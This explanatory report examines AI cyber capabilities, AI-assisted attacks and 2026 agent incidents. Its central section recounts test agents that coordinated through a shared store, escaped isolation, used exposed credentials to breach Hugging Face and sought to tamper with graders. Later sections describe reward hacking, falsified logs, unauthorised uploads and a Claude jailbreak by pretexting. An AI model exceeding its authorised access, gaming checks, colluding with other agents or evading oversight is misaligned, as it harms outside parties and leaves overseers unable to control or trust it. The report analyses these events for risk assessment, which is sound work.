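In June 2017 a program called NotPetya made the files on computers around the world permanently unreadable. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The attackers had hidden the program in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting package that a large share of Ukrainian firms used for their taxes. NotPetya spread through company networks without human help, partly by using a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier. It reached multinational companies through their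 Ukrainian offices. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

In July 2024, CrowdStrike, an American security company, accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending its customers a faulty update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. Parametrix, a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft, and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of this.

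Both programs caused so much damage because thousands of organisations relied on the same software and trusted its updates. If 10,000 organisations lose $500,000 each, the total is $5 billion. An attacker who has to break into each organisation separately will find it much harder to reach that total.

A single break-in can still cause losses on the scale of a disaster if many other businesses depend on the victim. In 2025 an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades such events for insurers, estimated the cost at £1.9 billion across about 5,000 organisations, including suppliers and dealers.

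### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability with "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model tries to take over without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to finish a range of this kind, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so the advance was not limited to one company.

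AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, over five months. It has modern security controls and no planted route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed. News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

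The five-hour figure in those headlines came from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network. The rate on other networks could be very different.

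AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone. It first estimated that this length doubles every eight months, then revised the estimate to under five months by February 2026, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The length grows 2.8-fold a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.3-fold if it doubles every five.

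OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety rules. According to Mathrubhumi English, this means the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A News reports that AISI's findings support the rating for both Astra models.

The model has this rating even though it often fails. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that, in its tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14% to 17% of the challenges in each of the first three groups. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels may not match what is difficult for a model.

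### What a simulated network leaves out

Large companies often employ a security team that watches for intruders day and night. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody investigated alarms or shut the intruder out. Defenders at a real company would have 15 hours to notice an attack of that length.

Several other features made the test easier. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, a Windows feature that protects passwords. The software lacked the latest security fixes. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block at the start. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that AISI described this as "a position of assumed compromise", although the models still had no login details.

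AISI nevertheless calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a reasonable claim about the models' skill, because a bigger budget, better supporting software or an experienced human partner could improve their performance. But the results are not a minimum for the models' success rate against real companies, because a good security team could make that rate much lower.

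Many organisations have no such team. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some British company networks on their own. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

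Low cost may matter as much as skill. If a human team spends $20,000 on each attempted break-in and succeeds one time in five, each success costs $100,000. An AI agent that spends $168 per attempt would spend only $16,800 per success, even if it succeeded just one time in a hundred. A school that could pay a $50,000 ransom would then be profitable for the agent to attack, but not for the human team. Apart from the $168, these numbers are invented, and they leave out the work of evading safeguards and collecting the money. But the example illustrates how AI could cause large-scale harm without another NotPetya, since 20,000 break-ins that cost $50,000 each would add up to $1 billion in losses spread across many victims.

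### What attackers have done with AI so far

The best-documented state case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few. The operators deceived Claude by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could use to check its account, and no estimate of losses.

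Three months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, and to threaten to publish it. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000. If each of the 17 victims had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than a hundredth of the threshold for large-scale harm.

AI-assisted attacks seem to have become much more common in the autumn of 2026. ITPro reports that the NCSC received more reports of them in November than in the previous six months combined. It gives no totals, and victims may now look harder for signs of AI than they did in the spring. According to the NCSC's account, as described in IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, attackers connect a model to ordinary hacking tools and run it as an agent. Some of the attacks shut down services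 or gave the intruders a foothold, but they exploited old weaknesses. The tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but did not let attackers do anything that an ordinary criminal could not already do.

The official count of serious attacks had not risen before then. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC handled 80 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2026. The NCSC's previous annual review counted 204. A change in the criteria might explain part of the fall. The count also ends just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

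The most prominent recent case is the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people. The department took several online services offline in late November 2026. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs it was "an AI-enabled attack". His office suggested only that the attack's speed and nature pointed to AI tools, according to ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026). The government has not explained how the attackers got in, or whether AI ran the intrusion or only helped people do it. Canada made a similar claim about a breach of its export-permit system.

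The universal credit website came back six days after an AI-enabled cyber-attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, but online pension services were still down on 2 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026). Payments to claimants continued throughout, and the department had found no evidence of lost customer data. If payments had also stopped, millions of people could have been left without money for rent and food.

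Some AI-assisted attacks fail. The search company Perplexity said it had blocked a two-week attack by an autonomous agent that made 48,000 requests in 13 minutes at its peak, or about 60 a second. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, which reports this claim, adds that Perplexity's investigation uncovered breaches at two other companies.

### Attacks without AI, and outages without attackers

In October and November 2026, hackers took over the refrigeration systems of supermarkets across Europe and warmed the food until shops had to throw it away. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) reports no evidence that AI was involved. The hackers exploited old controllers connected to the internet with weak or default passwords.

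Hacks of refrigeration systems affected more than 500 French stores in October, and the head of the Intermarché chain put the cost at "tens of millions of euros", according to Chandrashekar's *Europe Supermarket Fridge Cyberattack*. Cybernews' *Who's behind the wave of refrigerator hacks that hit Europe* reports that the security company Forescout found nearly 13,000 vulnerable refrigeration systems in 99 countries. A Belgian butcher lost about €15,000 of meat. If each vulnerable system had caused the same loss, the total would have been about €195 million, well short of a billion dollars. This is only a rough guide, because a large supermarket can lose far more than a butcher.

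Other failures that autumn may not have involved an attacker. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a week in November when organisations had a growing number of incidents but denied any cyberattack. Some blamed AI traffic that had overloaded their systems, and others blamed hastily installed security fixes. Mowshowitz is openly sarcastic about these denials, and Engadget notes that people were wondering whether AI attacks, or even rogue AI, had caused all the incidents. Neither offers evidence that links the outages, so a common AI cause remains a rumour. Overload and bad updates are ordinary explanations, and the CrowdStrike outage shows how much damage a bad update can do.

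| Event | Evidence that attackers used AI | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Detailed, but from Anthropic alone | None published |
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations, 2025 | Detailed, but from Anthropic alone | Some demands above $500,000 |
| DWP, November 2026 | Prime minister's statement, without published forensic findings | None published |
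| Perplexity, 2026 | The company's own account | None reported |
| Supermarket refrigeration, late 2026 | None | Tens of millions of euros in France in October |
| Outages blamed on overload or patching, November 2026 | None | None published |

None of the AI-assisted attacks in the table has a loss estimate close to $1 billion. But espionage losses are hard to value, and victims have reasons not to report them. A billion-dollar AI-assisted attack in the next few years seems quite likely, because attacks of that size already happen without AI and more attackers now use it. It will be harder to establish whether a particular attack would have caused as much damage without AI.

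### Who can move faster?

A software company can use AI to find flaws in its own product before release, and one correction can protect all its customers. Anthropic took this approach in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search important software for flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor base their optimism about computer security on earlier bug-finding tools, but they call the programme "important but insufficient" on its own in their Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Thompson.

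When a software fix is published, every customer has to install it, and its publication tells attackers that the flaw exists. As a simple model, suppose organisations take 30 days on average to install a fix, and the share still exposed after t days is e^(−t/30). If AI cuts the time attackers need to prepare from 30 days to one, the share of organisations still exposed when they strike rises from 37% to 97%. To bring that share back to 37%, organisations would have to install fixes in one day on average.

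Haigh advises dealing with weaknesses within hours. A large bank may be able to do that, but a hospital might have to wait for the manufacturer's approval before it updates a scanner's software, and some of its equipment may be too old to receive updates. The NCSC advises organisations to take such systems off the internet or replace them, which schools and small water companies often cannot afford. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace complains in Business Standard's *European supermarket fridges hit by cyberattacks again* that firms spend heavily on AI while the systems for food, water and power often run on hardware that nobody has funded since it was installed.

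Faster patching also carries a risk. CrowdStrike's faulty update was itself a security measure, and it reached millions of machines before anyone noticed the fault. A company can reduce this risk by sending an update to a few customers first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines that later crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99% would have had to wait, and an attacker might use the delay. Organisations that can isolate damaged systems and restore them from backups are better protected against both faulty updates and attacks.

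Safeguards on the strongest models can give defenders more time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky. The refusal rate on single requests is therefore an incomplete measure of how well the whole system works.

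No developer can monitor an open-weight model that runs on an attacker's own computers. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that these models trailed the leading closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. The lag could be longer, because AISI warns that it cannot predict from this comparison whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek has also said that it may stop releasing all its models openly, citing cyberattacks among its reasons.

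### When an intrusion can kill

Hospitals provide the clearest evidence that cyberattacks kill people. In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals, and the hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments. One of the hospital trusts later concluded that a long wait for a blood test had contributed to a patient's death. The health economists Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. They compared patients already in hospital when an attack began with similar patients at other times and places. The estimate leaves out people with other insurance, so the full toll was probably higher.

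Those deaths were spread over many attacks in six years. To kill hundreds of people, a single attack would probably have to disable many hospitals at once, for example through a shared supplier, or cut off something a whole region needs to survive.

A cyberattack could most obviously cause a disaster by cutting off electricity. In February 2021, a severe winter storm caused power failures that left millions of Texans without heating, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. A cyberattack that cut power for as long in similar weather could have comparable results. The outages caused by cyberattacks have so far been much shorter. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours by operating the equipment manually.

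The insurance market Lloyd's published a more extreme scenario in 2015, in which malicious software damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. Lloyd's estimated the economic loss at $243 billion, and at more than $1 trillion in the worst version. It considered the scenario improbable but technically possible. The physical damage makes it so expensive, because a company can restore its files in days but may wait months for a new generator.

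Attacks on water treatment, emergency call systems or the safety controls of chemical plants could also kill people. Such attacks often require knowledge of specialised equipment, and many of the targets have manual controls and mechanical safety devices that no software can override. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the models only had to take control of an office-style Windows network, so the test involved neither specialised equipment nor these safeguards.

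Attackers also need a reason to kill. Most criminals want a ransom, and mass deaths would bring a far larger police and military response than stolen files. States that could damage power grids have mostly held back, probably because their enemies could retaliate. The NCSC does not expect AI to change what hostile groups want (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). But if the necessary skill becomes easy to acquire, public safety will depend increasingly on the restraint of everyone who can run the software, rather than that of a few governments.

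## Could AI agents do great harm that nobody intended?

AI agents can do harm even when nobody wants them to. In July 2026, a developer was testing how well its agents could hack when they broke into a company without being asked to. The break-in did modest damage, but it is the best-documented case of agents doing something their makers had forbidden.

### The Hugging Face breach

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden code. The instructions ruled out other methods. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its products. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells to the public, and a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. In its August 2026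 technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the attack to the research model.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible, because the specified weakness gave no route to the flag. No model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI meant to keep its tens of thousands of agents isolated from one another. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help in an internal software store that the agents shared, and others found it and replied. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the safety group Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. They divided the work, sent each other assignments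 and developed rules for using shared files. Some began signing their messages cryptographically after one agent posted under another's name by mistake.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the calculated flags. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to falsify the record or tamper with the grading.

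That search led to Hugging Face, which hosts test data and records of earlier test runs. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials left exposed on the internet and shared them with the others. The next day, agents began running their own commands on the company's servers. In less than 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part.

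METR used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in answers or earlier test records. The grader was the main motive for about 60. OpenAI's account emphasizes the search for answers more. The labels are rough, because METR could check few of them by hand and the classifying model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. The investigators also had only six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public details from their report.

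The agents' reasoning shows that they knew the attack was not part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another declined to join what it described as malicious activity, and a third avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. Such reservations rarely changed what an agent did. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% joined the attack.

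The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and copied four private collections of code. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to concern hacking exercises and their solutions (Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers the public (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the break-in to the police. Even if the clean-up cost several million dollars, that would be less than a hundredth of the threshold for large-scale harm.

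The attack faded early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach three days later, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, 11 days after agents had first reached the internet, and linked it to the Hugging Face breach the next day.

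Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several chances to act. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the software store as a message board. The staff on call said there was no need to stop the run. A week later, agents crashed the store by generating too much traffic. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

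### How training can reward cheating

Much of a modern model's skill comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score often measures only the result, so a model can earn a high score in a way its makers did not intend. Engineers call this reward hacking.

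Impossible tasks make the problem worse. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a task, and five succeed by tampering with the test. If the task is solvable and 300 honest attempts also succeed, cheating accounts for less than 2% of the attempts that training reinforces. If the task is impossible, cheating accounts for all of them, because no honest attempt can succeed.

OpenAI found cases like this when it reviewed the models' training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, although the website had no function for this. It took control of the underlying computer, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training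 runs.

Training had also rewarded models for working together through an official messaging tool. OpenAI thinks this habit carried over to improvised message boards.

A developer can penalise the cheating it detects, but that also favours cheating that is harder to detect. OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or falsify records to fool an automated grader. The company says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. But METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, though all of those it noticed were small trials. Business Standard relays a claim by unnamed sources that some advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations. That is much weaker evidence than METR's transcripts, but if true, developers are losing one of their main ways of checking what a model is doing.

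This explanation does not require a model to have desires of its own. The Breakthrough Journal writers explain the breach in much the same way. They disagree with people who fear a loss of control mainly about how far the problem extends beyond the laboratory.

### Other incidents

Agents can also cause unintended harm without reward hacking. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director at Meta, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her main inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that the agent lost her safety instruction when it shortened its record of the conversation to save space. It then deleted more than 200 emails while she typed orders to stop.

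Anthropic's best-known incidents with AI agents began with human mistakes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests and broke into three organisations' systems. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes these incidents to misconfigured tests. In one of them, according to Hindustan Times, a model reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target's. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case by September.

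The law firm Lowenstein notes that the three original incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That is rare, but at that rate a company would expect about 43 such runs in a million similar tests.

OpenAI has disclosed the most cases. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that hid mistakes, looked for other people's access keys and uploaded files without permission. Parekh summarises press reports of a further round in late September, when OpenAI paused some of its training.

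| Date in 2026 | Developer | Test or live use | Reported damage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenClaw | Live use | More than 200 emails deleted | TechBriefly |
| Disclosed July–September | Anthropic | Four hacking tests | Personal data read or copied, records deleted, malicious software installed on real systems | Hindustan Times |
| August | Anthropic and OpenAI | Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | None given for 19 recorded actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 | Hindustan Times |
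| August | Meta | Misconfigured test environment | Entry into another company's systems | Parekh |
| Disclosed 16 September | OpenAI | Training, among other settings | Files uploaded to public websites, data invented | Fried and Sabin |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training | None given for an agent that left its isolated environment | Parekh |
| Disclosed 25 September | OpenAI | Training and testing | 53 ChatGPT users' images posted online | Parekh |
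| Disclosed late September | OpenAI | Apparently training or testing | Breach of an Australian government site linked to national health databases | Parekh |
| Disclosed 18 November | OpenAI | Not specified | None, because the agent never ran the scripts it wrote to copy outgoing email secretly | Hindustan Times |

OpenAI suspects that a safety measure, training meant to make models resist malicious instructions, caused the new kind of unsafe behaviour in the November case.

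Parekh cites a larger total from Axios, which reported that companies and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes. Some of these come from tests in which staff deliberately provoke a model into misbehaving, so the total is a poor guide to how much damage agents do in ordinary use.

### Is the danger confined to tests?

The Breakthrough Journal article says that every high-profile incident involved models in training, in settings designed to test their limits. It also says there is no clear evidence that commercial models with reasonable safeguards are dangerously misaligned, meaning that they behave in ways people don't intend. It compares the incidents to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to extremes to learn where it fails.

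The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases fit the first claim fairly well, because they happened during hacking tests. The comparison with test flights works less well, because an aircraft maker clears the airspace first, while these tests affected companies that had not agreed to take part.

In other cases, agents misbehaved during exercises that nobody had designed to provoke it. In May 2026, OpenAI gave one agent a spreadsheet to complete and another a task that needed a file of protein data. These were routine training exercises that happened to be impossible because the agents could not reach the files. The first agent tried to break into the software store, and the second left a note there asking other agents for the protein file. Another agent that needed the same file used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for it.

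Agents have also misbehaved while doing real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks took unwanted actions during limited internal use. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed these problems, and the company suspended access while it added monitoring. The incident with Yue's inbox happened outside the laboratories and involved an agent that anybody could use. The first claim, as stated in the Breakthrough Journal, is therefore wrong.

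The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. That count does not settle whether agents could do great harm, because acting against a user's intentions can be annoying without being dangerous.

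The evidence for the second claim is stronger. Yue lost emails, and no public case shows a commercial agent with its normal safeguards doing serious damage that nobody wanted. OpenAI reports that when it gave its models the instructions and supporting software from its products, their tendency to attack computer systems in ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run it checked. OpenAI sells these products and its experiments are preliminary, but they suggest that the safeguards work reasonably well.

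Safeguards that reduce failures a hundredfold still leave many if enough people use the product. Suppose one agent run in 1,000 attacks something in laboratory tests, and safeguards reduce that to one in 100,000. A service that handles a million runs a day would still have ten attacks a day. These rates are invented, and most such attacks would fail or do little harm.

The focus on commercial products also leaves out unreleased models. A rule that applied only once a model was released would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

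### Was this a loss of control?

In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel on AI presented its first report to the General Assembly. According to Hindustan Times, the panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Lacking any one of these abilities is enough, and the system need not be conscious or hostile.

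By that standard, OpenAI lost control of its agents for a time. It failed to direct them, since they broke their instructions, and failed to constrain them, since they left their isolated environment. It could still stop them, but only once it knew what they were doing. It began shutting the test down on 20 July.

At a conference in November 2026, Stuart Russell described the breach as one of several "significant loss of control events". He said that agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI's report partly supports this claim. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of part of its research systems, and some used a different internal model from the one that led the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI says its customer data and products were unaffected, so "a large part" is probably too strong.

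Fried and Sabin report that many security specialists think basic precautions would have prevented many of these incidents. OpenAI partly agrees, blaming both inadequate controls and models that improved faster than it expected. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is more alarmed, and writes on Planned Obsolescence that the breach is a major warning shot and may be the last one.

Both judgements are reasonable. Better controls could have contained these agents, but one of the richest AI companies in the world did not have them, even after two months of warning signs. Oversight has since improved. When an agent left its isolated environment on 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, although staff took at least two more hours to stop the training run. In July, the agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours.

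Russell's deeper worry is about systems far more capable than people, and the breach cannot show whether people could control those. It does offer some evidence for one part of the theory behind his worry, that AI systems tend to acquire resources that are useful for almost any goal. These agents collected credentials, internet access and computing power in pursuit of a test score.

The agents showed little sign of trying to survive. Some ended their own runs, or gave up their chance of passing, to gather information for the others. One reasoned that sacrificing itself was rational because its own prospects were already close to zero. This is not very reassuring, because a group of agents can be hard to stop even if no single agent resists being shut down. METR also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances.

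### What a deadlier accident would need

Nothing the agents reached at Hugging Face could injure anyone. A similar accident could more easily pass the billion-dollar threshold than kill hundreds of people, because software controls money directly. In August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes after it installed faulty trading software that was far simpler than a language model.

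Russell says financial markets are one place where agents could escape control next. Hindustan Times reports that several American banks are limiting what their agents can access. India's central bank has proposed that financial firms be able to override or switch off the models they use.

To cause deaths, agents would have to disrupt something that people need to stay alive, but they could do so unintentionally. The crash of OpenAI's software store in July was a side effect of heavy use. Parekh notes that OpenAI's agents also caused a shutdown at RubyGems, a service for programmers. A similar overload at a company that runs blood tests for hospitals, or at an emergency call centre, could delay treatment. Hundreds of deaths would probably require a much longer or wider failure than the one that followed the 2024 attack on London's blood-testing service.

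The agents would also have to keep going after people tried to stop them. In July they depended on OpenAI's computers, so the attack faded when their runs ended. Schneier compares the breach to the Morris worm, which a graduate student, Robert Morris, released in 1988. The worm copied itself between machines much faster than he intended. Morris had no central switch to turn it off, and it disabled an estimated 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet.

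An AI model that copied itself onto other people's machines would be similarly hard to remove. But a frontier model needs many specialised chips, so running copies would be expensive and fairly easy to notice. Neither OpenAI's report nor METR's describes the agents copying the model itself to outside computers.

Schneier also asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the American computer crime law used to convict Morris. One difference is that Morris deliberately released his program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay contained. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If courts require a person to have intended the break-in, a company could escape criminal liability for damage its agents do,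 though its victims might still sue for negligence.

### Could it end in extinction?

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND asked whether AI could kill everyone. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate. They did not estimate how likely any of these was.

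They ruled out nuclear war as a cause of human extinction because there are too few warheads, but they did not rule out disease. A germ that killed 99.99% of a population of 8.2 billion would leave 820,000 survivors, far more than the species needs to recover. A combination of germs might come closer to killing everybody, but an AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

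Ordinary global warming would also leave some places habitable. RAND's team was more worried about industrial gases that trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of them might make the whole planet uninhabitable.

The Breakthrough Journal writers object that an AI able to take over chemical plants in secret could presumably build more warheads too. RAND has a partial answer, because warheads, unlike the gases, need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments guard closely. The quantity of gas needed is a stronger objection. The world emits roughly 9,000 tonnes a year of sulphur hexafluoride, one of the most potent of these gases. At that rate, emitting 300 million tonnes would take more than 30,000 years. To release that much within decades, an AI would have to build an enormous industry without anyone stopping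 it, even though scientists routinely measure such gases in the air.

RAND's team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause human extinction. The incidents of 2026 provide partial evidence of only one of them.

| Capability in RAND's study | Evidence from the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | None. The Hugging Face agents pursued a test score |
| Control of the physical systems that create the threat | None. They controlled data-processing servers |
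| The ability to win people's help and avoid detection | Partial. OpenAI took 11 days to notice, and models tried to manipulate people in British tests |
| The ability to survive without people to maintain it | None. The attack faded when the agents' runs ended |

The researchers added that extinction could not happen by accident in any of their scenarios. People who share Russell's view would dispute the need for an explicit objective, because they think a very capable system could destroy humanity as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, much as people have wiped out species by turning their habitat into farmland. RAND examined only methods that people already understand, and a system much more capable than its makers might find others. It is hard to rule out that possibility or to support it with evidence.

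An agent would still need control of weapons or dangerous germs to start a nuclear war or a deadly epidemic itself, even one far short of extinction, and no agent is known to have gained that control. Accidentally causing hospitals, payments or power to fail would require much less. The most useful evidence from 2026 about such failures is how long people took to notice that something had gone wrong and to stop it.

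## Are the AI companies' warnings a way of selling the product?

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed most of the agent incidents of 2026 themselves, and some of their staff give the most alarming forecasts. Both companies profit when people believe AI is powerful, so critics suspect the warnings are a kind of advertising.

### The case for suspicion

A company that calls its product dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful, and they may assume it can handle routine work such as insurance paperwork. Investors may also see the danger as a sign of power and fear missing the most important technology in history. Legislators who take the danger seriously may pass rules that a rich company can follow easily but a start-up cannot. Debate about extinction also draws attention away from fraud, bad medical advice and the other harms AI does now.

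The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), argues that the industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity on everyone else. He says technology companies exploited old tales about intelligent machines and built a myth of geniuses whose creations outsiders cannot understand. He thinks this worked so well that the companies now seem to believe the story themselves. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel used the term "criti-hype" for a related problem, in which critics accept a seller's claims about a product's power, for example by warning that an app will control people's minds.

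Other critics think companies use safety in their marketing more than danger. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accuses Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" as marketing while neglecting everyday errors and misuse (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*). Her accusation could be true even if the dangers that companies warn about are real.

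### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | If the warnings are only a sales pitch | If the companies believe them |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Hardly anyone gives up money over the danger | Some people do |
| Precautions | Rare, unless customers or courts demand them | Common, even when nobody demands them |
| Documents for investors | Danger features in the pitch | Danger appears as a threat to the business |
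| People with nothing to sell | Little reason to share the concern | Some share it |

People make sacrifices for myths they believe, so Ball's version predicts the same sacrifices as sincere belief does. Sacrifices can therefore show that the companies aren't lying, but not that their warnings are correct.

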